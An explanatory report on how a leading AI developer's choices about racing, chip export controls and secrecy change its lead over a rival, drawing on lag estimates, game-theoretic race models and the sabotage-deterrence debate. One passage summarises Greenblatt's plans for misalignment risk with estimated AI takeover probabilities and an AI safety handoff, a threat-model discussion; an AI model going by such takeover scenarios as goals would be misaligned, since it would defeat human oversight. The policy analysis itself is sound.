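# How Strategy Changes the Size of an AI Lead

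## What is an AI lead, and why do strategists treat it as given?

An AI lead is how far the developer with the most capable artificial intelligence is ahead of the next developer. The developers may be companies or countries, and in 2026 writers on the subject usually have the United States in mind as the leader and China as the follower. The size of the lead matters to them because a leader well ahead can spend some months testing its systems, or learning how to control them, and still be ahead when it resumes. If the follower is close, the leader cannot do this, or believes it cannot. Much strategic advice about advanced AI therefore starts with an estimate of the lead and then considers what a sensible company or government would do with a lead of that size.

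### Gap, lag and catch-up time

An AI "lead" can mean three different quantities, which Gan (2026) distinguishes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival AI powers that consider pausing together. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two actors' best systems at one moment, in the units of whatever test is used. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. Most published estimates give the calendar lag, since anyone can calculate it from test scores and release dates. A leader considering slowing down needs to know the catch-up time, which can't be measured from past releases because the leader has not stopped.

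A small example shows how much calendar lag and catch-up time can differ. Suppose the leader and follower each gain 2 points a month on some test, and the follower is 12 points behind, so the calendar lag is six months. Only half a point of the follower's monthly gain comes from its own research, meaning the progress it would make without learning anything from the leader. The other point and a half comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that the leader published or that the follower copied or stole. If the leader now stops, the follower still gains nearly 2 points in the first month, but it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If diffusion falls in proportion to the remaining gap, as Gan assumes, the follower is still about 3.6 points behind after six months. By then it gains a little under 1 point a month, and its pace keeps falling towards half a point, so it catches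 up only after about eleven months, nearly twice the calendar lag.

The same lag in time also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If both actors gained 4 points a month instead of 2, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 24 points instead of 12. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that the best models gained 6 points a year before September 2024 and have gained 14 a year since, after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At those rates, the gap produced by a seven-month lag has grown from about 3.5 points to about 8.

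In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both numbers are judgements he took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he gives the follower as much compute (the chips, data centers and power for training and running AI) as the leader but keeps the six-month lag, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than the lag because, in the model, compute keeps growing and research speeds up as systems improve. The formula behind these results depends on the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. A planner therefore cannot tell from a six-month lag alone whether the leader has a year of room or less than five months.

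### Estimates from late 2026

Most public estimates of an AI lead compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models let customers use them only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a general index of ability and the release of each major open-weight model with that score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. A calendar lag grows by one day every day until the follower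 releases a better model, so any such figure depends partly on when it is measured.

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, up from Epoch AI's earlier average of three months and about 7 points. At 14 points a year, four months would be fewer than 5 points, so either frontier progress had sped up again by 2026 or the conversion is rough because new models raise scores in jumps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete and found 4.4 months. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

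The gap looks larger in hacking and computer defense. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on narrow tasks and seven months on longer simulated attacks. It had measured lags of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

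Estimates of the gap between the United States and China rest more on judgement. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, said at Harvard in October 2026 that the American advantage was "somewhere in the order of six months or so" (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed at the same event that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projected that American restrictions may leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

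| Who trails whom | Yardstick | Calendar lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind best public closed model | General index, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight behind closed models | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Cyber ability | 6–7 months | Barry |
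| China behind the United States | Sullivan's judgement | About 6 months | The Harvard Crimson |
| China behind the United States | Projection under current restrictions | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model, so on Raschka's measure China is about three months behind, half of what Sullivan said. (The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind, so the gap for open models depends on which country's models are counted.) Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards questions they can see, which makes a follower look closer than it is. If that is the explanation, the private tests are the better guide to ability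 on new problems, and the three-month estimates are somewhat too low.

Some published figures measure gaps in capability and do not translate into months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported that the best Chinese models were within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest difference on record. Whether that gap is small depends on how hard the last few points are to gain, which the percentage does not show.

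All these numbers date a model from its release, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that withholds its strongest system for months is further ahead than public charts show, although the follower may be withholding one too. The late-2026 evidence suggests a lag of between three and ten months, depending on the ability measured, and the size of the error is unknown.

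### Strategy maps

To turn such numbers into advice, planners often use a strategy map, which lists a recommended strategy for each combination of conditions. These conditions include the size of the lead, takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from matching human experts to far surpassing them), and the offense–defense balance (whether AI of a given ability helps attackers more than defenders). For a leader with a long lead and a slow takeoff, the recommendation might be to slow down on its own. For one with a short lead and a fast takeoff, it might be to seek an agreement with its rival while there is time. Planners look up the strategy that fits the facts, so they treat the lead as what decision theorists call a state of the world, a condition that affects the outcome but does not depend on the choice.

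A related practice is to map possible futures without attaching a strategy to each. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built five scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI by consulting experts, identifying the main uncertain parameters and examining how their values combine. They also write that today's policy decisions will shape the outcomes for decades. If they are right, strategists need to ask whether each parameter is a condition under which policy operates or a result of policy.

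In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published the best-known scheme linking time to strategy. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend). It orders them by how much political will each requires, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice for safety.

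Plan A needs the most political will. Strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years to invest heavily in safety and to let AI advance slowly and under control. In Plan B there is no such cooperation, but the US government secures one to three years of lead time and devotes them to focused safety work. In Plan C, a leading AI company without government backing uses its own lead of two to nine months to make its systems safe. It aims for a quick handoff, in which people pass the remaining safety work to AI systems they have reason to trust. Greenblatt expects that handoff to be rough. In Plan D, even the company is mostly unwilling. A small team inside it uses a limited share of the compute to get what safety research it can out of the AI systems and to prepare for a handoff that is plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying, so the priority becomes raising political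 will.

Greenblatt estimates the probability of AI takeover under each plan, from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. He puts it at around 45 percent under Plan D, which is roughly how things stood when he wrote. These are one researcher's guesses, and their order is more persuasive than their size. The estimated risk is lower for plans that allow more months of safety work.

In Greenblatt's scheme, the time available depends partly on whether the US government decides to act, so a planner cannot simply find out whether the world has ten years, two years or five months and pick the plan that fits. Plan B does not assume better engineers or a weaker rival than Plan C. Its lead is at least twelve months, rather than at most nine, because the US government has decided to act and can do things that a company cannot, such as restricting a rival's supply of chips.

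Plan A's ten years are not a lead in any of the three senses, because the follower slows down too. The time for safety work can therefore grow while the capability gap stays the same. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later version of the plan, is a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation. In it, joint action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The technology and the two countries are the same in both cases, so the whole delay comes from policy.

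Greenblatt concludes that people working on the problem should put most of their effort into advancing Plans C and D. That is reasonable advice for someone who has little influence over political will and has to bet on how much there will be, but it would be odd advice for a president, who can still largely decide how much there will be.

### The case for a fixed lead

Many of the people who use these schemes are right to take the lead as given. The safety team in Plan D has no say over how fast its own company moves, let alone over Chinese laboratories. Even a whole company may be too small to affect the gap between countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. If one of the three American companies stopped, the other two would still set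 the American frontier, and if one of the Chinese developers failed, another would take its place. A company can waste its own lead over the next company, but it has much less power over the gap between the two countries, which is the one governments ask about.

Strategists also treat the lead as given because the resources behind it grow slowly. Chip factories take years to build and researchers take years to train, so a government can't get more of either within a few months. Sullivan credits the American lead largely to advanced chips. He said China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, the main American designer, and a ratio like that does not reverse within the months that a strategy map covers. But he also said that smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad raise China's effective share to nearly 40 percent, which weakens the argument. If so, about nine tenths of the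 compute that China can use reaches it through channels that American policy might narrow or widen, and this access can change faster than chip production can.

The strongest evidence for a fixed lead is the historical record. Epoch AI found, in data that run to the end of 2025, that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag remained a matter of months even as reasoning models appeared and spending rose greatly. Sullivan's figure of six months in late 2026 is close to that average. A planner who assumed a lead of about half a year in 2023 and never revised it would not have been far wrong.

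Still, a range of four to 14 months is wide for a company considering a six-month delay, which would use up a four-month lead but not a 14-month one. Single releases have also changed the estimate considerably. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which charts open-weight models over time, puts DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 nearly ten months behind the closed models. Raschka puts the same company's R1, which followed in January 2025, 130 days behind at release. The two sources use different indexes, so the actual drop may be smaller, but it happened within weeks. The gap can widen as quickly. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, described the gap as "narrow and fragile".

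There is also reason to expect a steady calendar lag even where strategy matters a great deal. The follower in the earlier example is 12 points behind, and gains half a point a month from its own research and the rest from diffusion. If the leader alone doubles its speed, from 2 points a month to 4, the gap widens. The follower then has more to learn from the leader, so diffusion speeds up too, until the gap stops growing at 28 points and the follower is again keeping pace. The lag has risen only from six months to seven, a change too small to distinguish from measurement error. But the capability gap has more than doubled, and the catch-up time has risen from eleven months to nearly seventeen. When a follower relies mostly on diffusion, its lag hardly varies, so an observer who sees only the lag will learn little about how fast the leader is moving or how much the follower's own research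 contributes.

Between 2023 and 2025, American developers competed at close to full speed, and no leader tried a long pause. The figures therefore measure the lag only under those conditions, and we cannot infer from them how large the lag would be if the leader slowed down for a year or cut off most of what the follower learns from it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this their main complaint about the public debate. What a planner needs to know, they argue, is what the gap between the United States and China would look like if the United States slowed down. To answer that, they divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States. The American-derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation,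 the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. They single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and because American companies could do something about it.

There are early signs that decisions by the US government and American AI companies may have already delayed a Chinese model. Z.AI has missed the planned November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. A developer's calendar lag grows by a day for each day between releases, so an extra six months could add up to six months to Moonshot's maximum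 lag, though another Chinese developer might release a model in the meantime. A late model is weaker evidence than a measured change in the lag, and Z.AI released a smaller model that same week, with a new design that the company says matches systems about three times its size.

This report tests the claim that the size of an AI lead depends partly on the leader's own choices about whether to race or slow down, whom to allow to buy chips, and how well to guard what it knows. The effect matters to a planner only if it is large enough to change which strategy is best.

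## Does racing make a rival speed up, give up or strike back?

A leader can try to lengthen its lead by working faster. How much it gains depends partly on the follower, which may put more into its own research, put in less because the contest looks lost, try to damage the leader's program, or carry on as before.

In the previous section's example, the leader doubled its speed from 2 points a month to 4, while the follower's own research stayed at half a point a month. The table adds two cases in which the follower reacts, to show how much the reaction matters. Its figures are for when the gap has stopped changing.

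| Follower's reaction | Own research, points a month | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leader speeds up | 0.5 | 12 points | 6 months | 11 months |
| Carries on as before | 0.5 | 28 points | 7 months | 17 months |
| Doubles its own research | 1 | 24 points | 6 months | 11 months |
| Halves its own research | 0.25 | 30 points | 7.5 months | 22 months |

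If the follower also doubles its research, the leader's extra speed gives it no extra time for safety work. The leader is further ahead in ability, but both sides reach any dangerous level of ability sooner. If the follower is discouraged and halves its research, the same speed-up doubles the catch-up time. Sabotage could also undo the gain. A follower that kept to its previous pace but halted the leader for six months would shrink the gap from 28 points to 11, and the catch-up time from 17 months to fewer than 11.

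### Speeding up

The usual reason to expect a rival to speed up is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies. Germany therefore had reason to fear the British navy whatever Britain intended.

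States that suspect each other of arming can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants supremacy and all would prefer to have few weapons. Jervis compares them to hunters who would all rather catch a stag together than a rabbit alone. If one hunter suspects that another will run after a rabbit, he goes after one himself, and the stag escapes.

The strength of the security dilemma depends most on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive that mistake can wait to see what its rival does. When Americans debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how vulnerable the country was. Opponents thought the US had a wide enough margin of safety that it would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Jervis adds that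 leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built or if both built, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

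Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, ignoring the possibility that China would pause too. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that such talk can create the race it describes. When one country invests more, the other sees the investment as hostile and responds, and the first then takes that response as proof that the race was real.

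The security dilemma gives a follower a motive to react, which it can do by researching more or by taking greater risks with the technology it already has. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each state has a level of knowledge (1, 2 or 3) and the same fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It then decides whether to use the technology now and, if so, how powerful a version to use, up to the limit of its knowledge. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that uses a version one level below its limit runs a smaller risk, and a state at level 3 runs none.

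In the model used by Stafford and colleagues, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Winning the race leaves a state's payoff unchanged, while losing lowers it by between 0 and 1, an amount they call enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. Where the model has several equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing only its own strategy), they report the safest, so their results are best cases.

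In their main result about relative knowledge, whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a single attempt with level-1 technology ends the contest, in victory or disaster.

- If the product is no more than twice the disaster risk of a state that holds back by one level, neither state uses the technology until someone has mastered it, and there is no risk.
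- If the product is higher but below a second threshold, the laggard waits until it has caught up. A tie is then riskier than a gap.
- If the product is above the second threshold, the laggard gambles at once, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

They proved this for cases where holding back is safe enough, the risk of using the most powerful version is intermediate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. They compared the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat and runners far behind have given up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting corners.

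Making the most powerful version of the technology slightly safer can raise the total risk, because a state may then be willing to use it. In one example with low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Total risk falls at each of these thresholds, even though each attempt has become more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues proved this pattern for tied states, under conditions on how well the weaker technology works and how safe it is to hold back. They also found it in calculations for unequal states.

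More enmity never lowers the risk. A burst of speed is therefore most dangerous when it leaves a hostile rival behind but still able to win. In this model knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so the leader cannot speed up the laggard's research, only make the laggard more reckless. A reckless laggard may win, or cause a disaster, without ever catching up in knowledge.

### Giving up

Economists have studied when a rival gives up in a race for a patent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when a firm that is behind should quit. In their model, two firms seek the same patent, and research costs each a fixed amount per month. The longer a firm has already spent on research, the more likely it is to make the discovery in the next month. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'.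 If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once.

The proof works backwards from a later date. If both firms kept going, the one with the head start would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a competitor. From then on it would never quit, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to start, even though it might have won by luck.

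The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. When research has two stages, a follower may finish the first stage before the leader and become the favorite. Firms that are nearly level can then compete hard, and a firm drops out once its rival is far enough ahead. Delays in learning what the other firm is doing have a similar effect, because they let a follower catch up before the leader can respond. As the delay approaches zero, the smallest head start is again enough to drive the follower out.

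Two later models let firms vary their effort. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro likewise found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) that both firms increase their research effort if the follower catches up.

If these models are right, the same burst of speed can lengthen a large lead but fail to lengthen a small one. A follower far behind may respond by cutting its research, which moves it towards the bottom row of the table. A close follower will keep working hard and may come to believe that it has to match the leader. A burst big enough to open a wide gap could still discourage a close follower, but the leader would first have to get through the hardest part of the contest. Stafford and colleagues expect effort and corner-cutting to both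 peak around the point where a follower is about to give up.

Laboratory evidence for the theory is weak. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an experiment based on Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts. Wide gaps did not bring the race close to monopoly, so followers apparently give up less readily than the model predicts.

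A follower in AI may also be slower to quit than a follower in a patent race. A patent race has one prize, while a company with the second-best model can still sell it. The patent models also leave out diffusion. In the example at the start of this section, even a follower that did no research of its own would stay eight months behind the leader by copying, though it would never catch up completely, even if the leader stopped. Stafford and colleagues do expect that a state facing very high costs in one technology would usually prefer to invest in another or seek advantage elsewhere, so a discouraged state would probably redirect its effort instead of ending it.

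### Striking back

A state that expects its rival to dominate it has much more to lose than a firm in a patent race, which risks a limited amount of money. A gap wide enough to discourage a firm may therefore alarm a state. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a claim that Hendrycks made earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

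Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A state with sole control of such a system could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might be able to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. They could sabotage its AI projects, because advanced AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to hide or bury, on companies with lax security and on fragile supply chains. Sabotage could begin with covert interference or cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centers as a last resort.

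Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to peak when AI systems begin to do AI research without people, which they call an intelligence recursion. A lead of a few months could then quickly become overwhelming. Rivals might therefore still attack the leader later, even if its lead is small today.

If mutual deterrence worked, neither side would gain a lead by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race would speed both up. The leader would get more time for safety work, but only because its rival had slowed down too.

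Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that it lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously calls for an attack. A rival may not know how far a project has progressed. Sabotage may not do lasting damage, since the victim can rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere. The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. In a 2018 policy review, the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response.

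Other critics focus on one or two of these weaknesses. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a rival could not monitor the proposed red lines and might not believe the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the plan's designers admit. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat gives a state little reason to stop its program, because it loses the program whether it stops or carries on and is sabotaged.

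Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging sabotage by the standards of retaliation. A state would sabotage a project to stop it, so it does not matter whether the victim can tell who did it. They add that threats can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. They answer Rehman's objection by arguing that the threat is useful even against a state determined to go on, because it forces that state to spend money on protection instead of research.

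The objections give strong reason to doubt that mutual threats would keep the peace, but weaker reason for a leader nearing dominance to count on being left alone. An interruption of a few months would matter to a leader who is only a few months ahead. Fear of escalation is the best reason to expect restraint, but it applies more to missile strikes than to sabotaging a training run, so any interference seems more likely to be quiet and deniable.

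A leader can protect itself against covert sabotage and cyberattack, though doing so slows it somewhat. *Against racing to AGI* warns that making frontier projects almost immune to these attacks would be dangerous, because a rival that still wanted to stop the projects could do so only with missiles.

### Acting on a mistaken lead

A follower reacts to the lead it thinks its rival has, which may be far from the true one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states that decide how much performance to give up for safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning, but luck matters too. A race is highly decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. The paper compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public.

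When information is public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow gap cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information makes a disaster more likely if the race is very decisive and less likely otherwise. In an illustration that assumes high enmity, it raises the risk of disaster once a state level with its rival could increase its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of its possible safety.

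Their main historical example of a false belief is the American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had 40 by then, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

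Soviet leaders hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this failed because the Soviets never backed up their claim. The Americans thought they were behind but could not tell by how much, so they built quickly.

The false belief cannot explain the whole American buildup, since most of the missiles came after 1961, when the government knew the belief was false. An arms program that starts from a mistaken fear can apparently continue after the mistake is discovered. The case also counts against applying the patent models to great powers, because a rich state that believed it was well behind did not drop out.

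Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast it with two cases in which beliefs were closer to the truth or a rival knew too little to react. The Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite program low priority, then sped it up, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers who built the model also chose the cases.

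Chinese leaders can see the AI models that American companies release but not the ones they keep private, and outside estimates of the American lead differ widely. The US government has also announced that it is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Claiming to be winning while keeping the real position secret is close to what the Soviet Union tried in 1957, and it could push China to speed up for the same reason the United States did then.

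### How Chinese developers have reacted so far

The most detailed argument that rivals react to American speed concerns the first reasoning models. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1 when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, which researchers had only suspected. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the most significant example of a wider pattern in which a leader that speeds up causes its competitors to speed up too.

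It is hard to know whether DeepSeek would have built R1 without o1. DeepSeek had probably begun similar work before o1 appeared, because four months is very little time to conceive, develop and train a new kind of model. The release of o1 may then have helped it decide which project to back. DeepSeek had reason to use a method that had just been shown to work, whether or not it feared American power. Meta, an American company, responded similarly to R1, reportedly setting up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

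American policy turned openly towards racing in 2025. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, and six months later the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". The American lead did not visibly grow over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. It was down to months by the time R1 was released, and it seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models.

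The lag's fall from years to months cannot be a reaction to the new policy, because DeepSeek had built R1 before the policy began. The fall to weeks did not last, since Moonshot's next flagship was already two months behind when its weights came out in November. We can't tell from the broadly steady lag since 2023 whether Chinese developers sped up, because the table at the start of this section shows nearly the same lag for a follower that doubles its research as for one that carries on as before.

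Spending would be a better sign of provocation than test scores, but Chinese spending began too early to be a reaction to American announcements in 2025 and 2026. Stafford and colleagues were already describing heavy Chinese state investment in chip production in 2022. The later announcements may have increased that investment. The initial investment may also have been a response to earlier American moves, including the chip restrictions discussed in the next section. Chow describes the Chinese strategy as "fast following", which means planning from the start to copy whatever the leader does. Faster American progress gives a fast follower more to copy but doesn't change its plan.

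None of these events shows a Chinese company or ministry spending more because the United States had sped up. Imitation explains them at least as well as alarm does, and the imitation would have happened even if the two countries had been friends.

Limited access to chips is another reason to doubt that American speed provokes much extra research. A developer that already uses every chip it can get has none to add when a rival speeds up. At least some Chinese developers seem close to this position, including Moonshot, which depends heavily on computing power abroad. If so, the table row in which the follower carries on as before describes China best, and American speed does lengthen the catch-up time.

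This objection is strong over months but weaker over several years, because a government can pay for more chip factories and power stations. In the meantime, a developer can move chips from serving customers to research, copy more from the leader, or react in ways that need little compute, such as skipping safety tests. A rival that cannot go any faster can still slow down, so American restraint might change Chinese behavior even where American speed would not.

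*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is more pessimistic about restraint. It models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. A disaster would strike both sides whoever caused it, so waiting protects neither. The side that comes second also gets almost nothing, so neither has a reason to wait, however bad the disaster would be. If the model describes the present, the rival will race whether or not the leader slows down. But this conclusion depends on second place being worth so little.

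Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, so the first developer to reach a new ability gets a temporary advantage that others soon copy. Developers also compete on more than ability, because customers care about cost, speed and reliability. A Chinese developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to get ahead in efficiency, and a developer that leads on one measure may be behind on another.

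They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than the ideas behind an AI model. They also doubt that an AI system that rapidly improves itself would secure a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

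Hendrycks and Khoja consider self-improvement the most plausible route to dominance. If Arbel and Tokson are right, speeding up gives the leader a few months over a rival that will keep copying. The leader could gain far more if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but the rival would then have its strongest reason to attack.

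## How much do chip export controls lengthen a lead?

A leader can also lengthen its lead by slowing the follower. The United States has tried to slow China mainly with export controls, which are government limits on selling a rival country advanced chips or the machines that make them.

### From fewer chips to a longer lag

A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to improve its models. It also has to train smaller models, or train them for less time. Both slow its research. Export controls lengthen the lead only after a delay, because the developer still has the chips it bought earlier. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that developers have trained frontier models on each recent generation of chips for about four years.

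Suppose export controls halve the follower's own research in the first section's example, from 0.5 points a month to 0.25, while the leader still gains 2 points a month. The gap widens from 12 points to 14, and the lag grows from six months to seven. Less than two thirds of that increase comes in the first eight months. Even with no research of its own, the follower would stay within eight months of the leader by copying, as in the previous section. For the lag to double from six months to a year, the follower would have to absorb the leader's knowledge at half the speed. A chip shortage could contribute to that slowdown, since a developer needs chips to train on what it has copied.

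The controls can fail in several ways, including when companies stockpile before a restriction begins. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. HBM supplies data to the processors in leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and expects it to run out in 2026.

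Chips also reach China illegally. The policy paper *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Renting chips was even easier, because until November 2026 the law covered their sale but not their remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 have the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which about 9 million H100s' worth is commercially available to rent.

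A follower can also learn to do more with the chips it has. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese developers focusing on efficiency because they lack chips and capital. Anthropic argues, however, that efficient algorithms are no substitute for compute, because developers need compute to run the many experiments that lead to them. Once a method is public, a leader with more chips can use it too, so efficiency reduces the harm from a shortage without removing the leader's advantage.

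### The controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has been tightening limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. In November 2023 it began requiring licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China even when the chips were going to another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Nvidia could still sell China weaker chips designed to fall below the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, five times as many as Huawei reportedly made.

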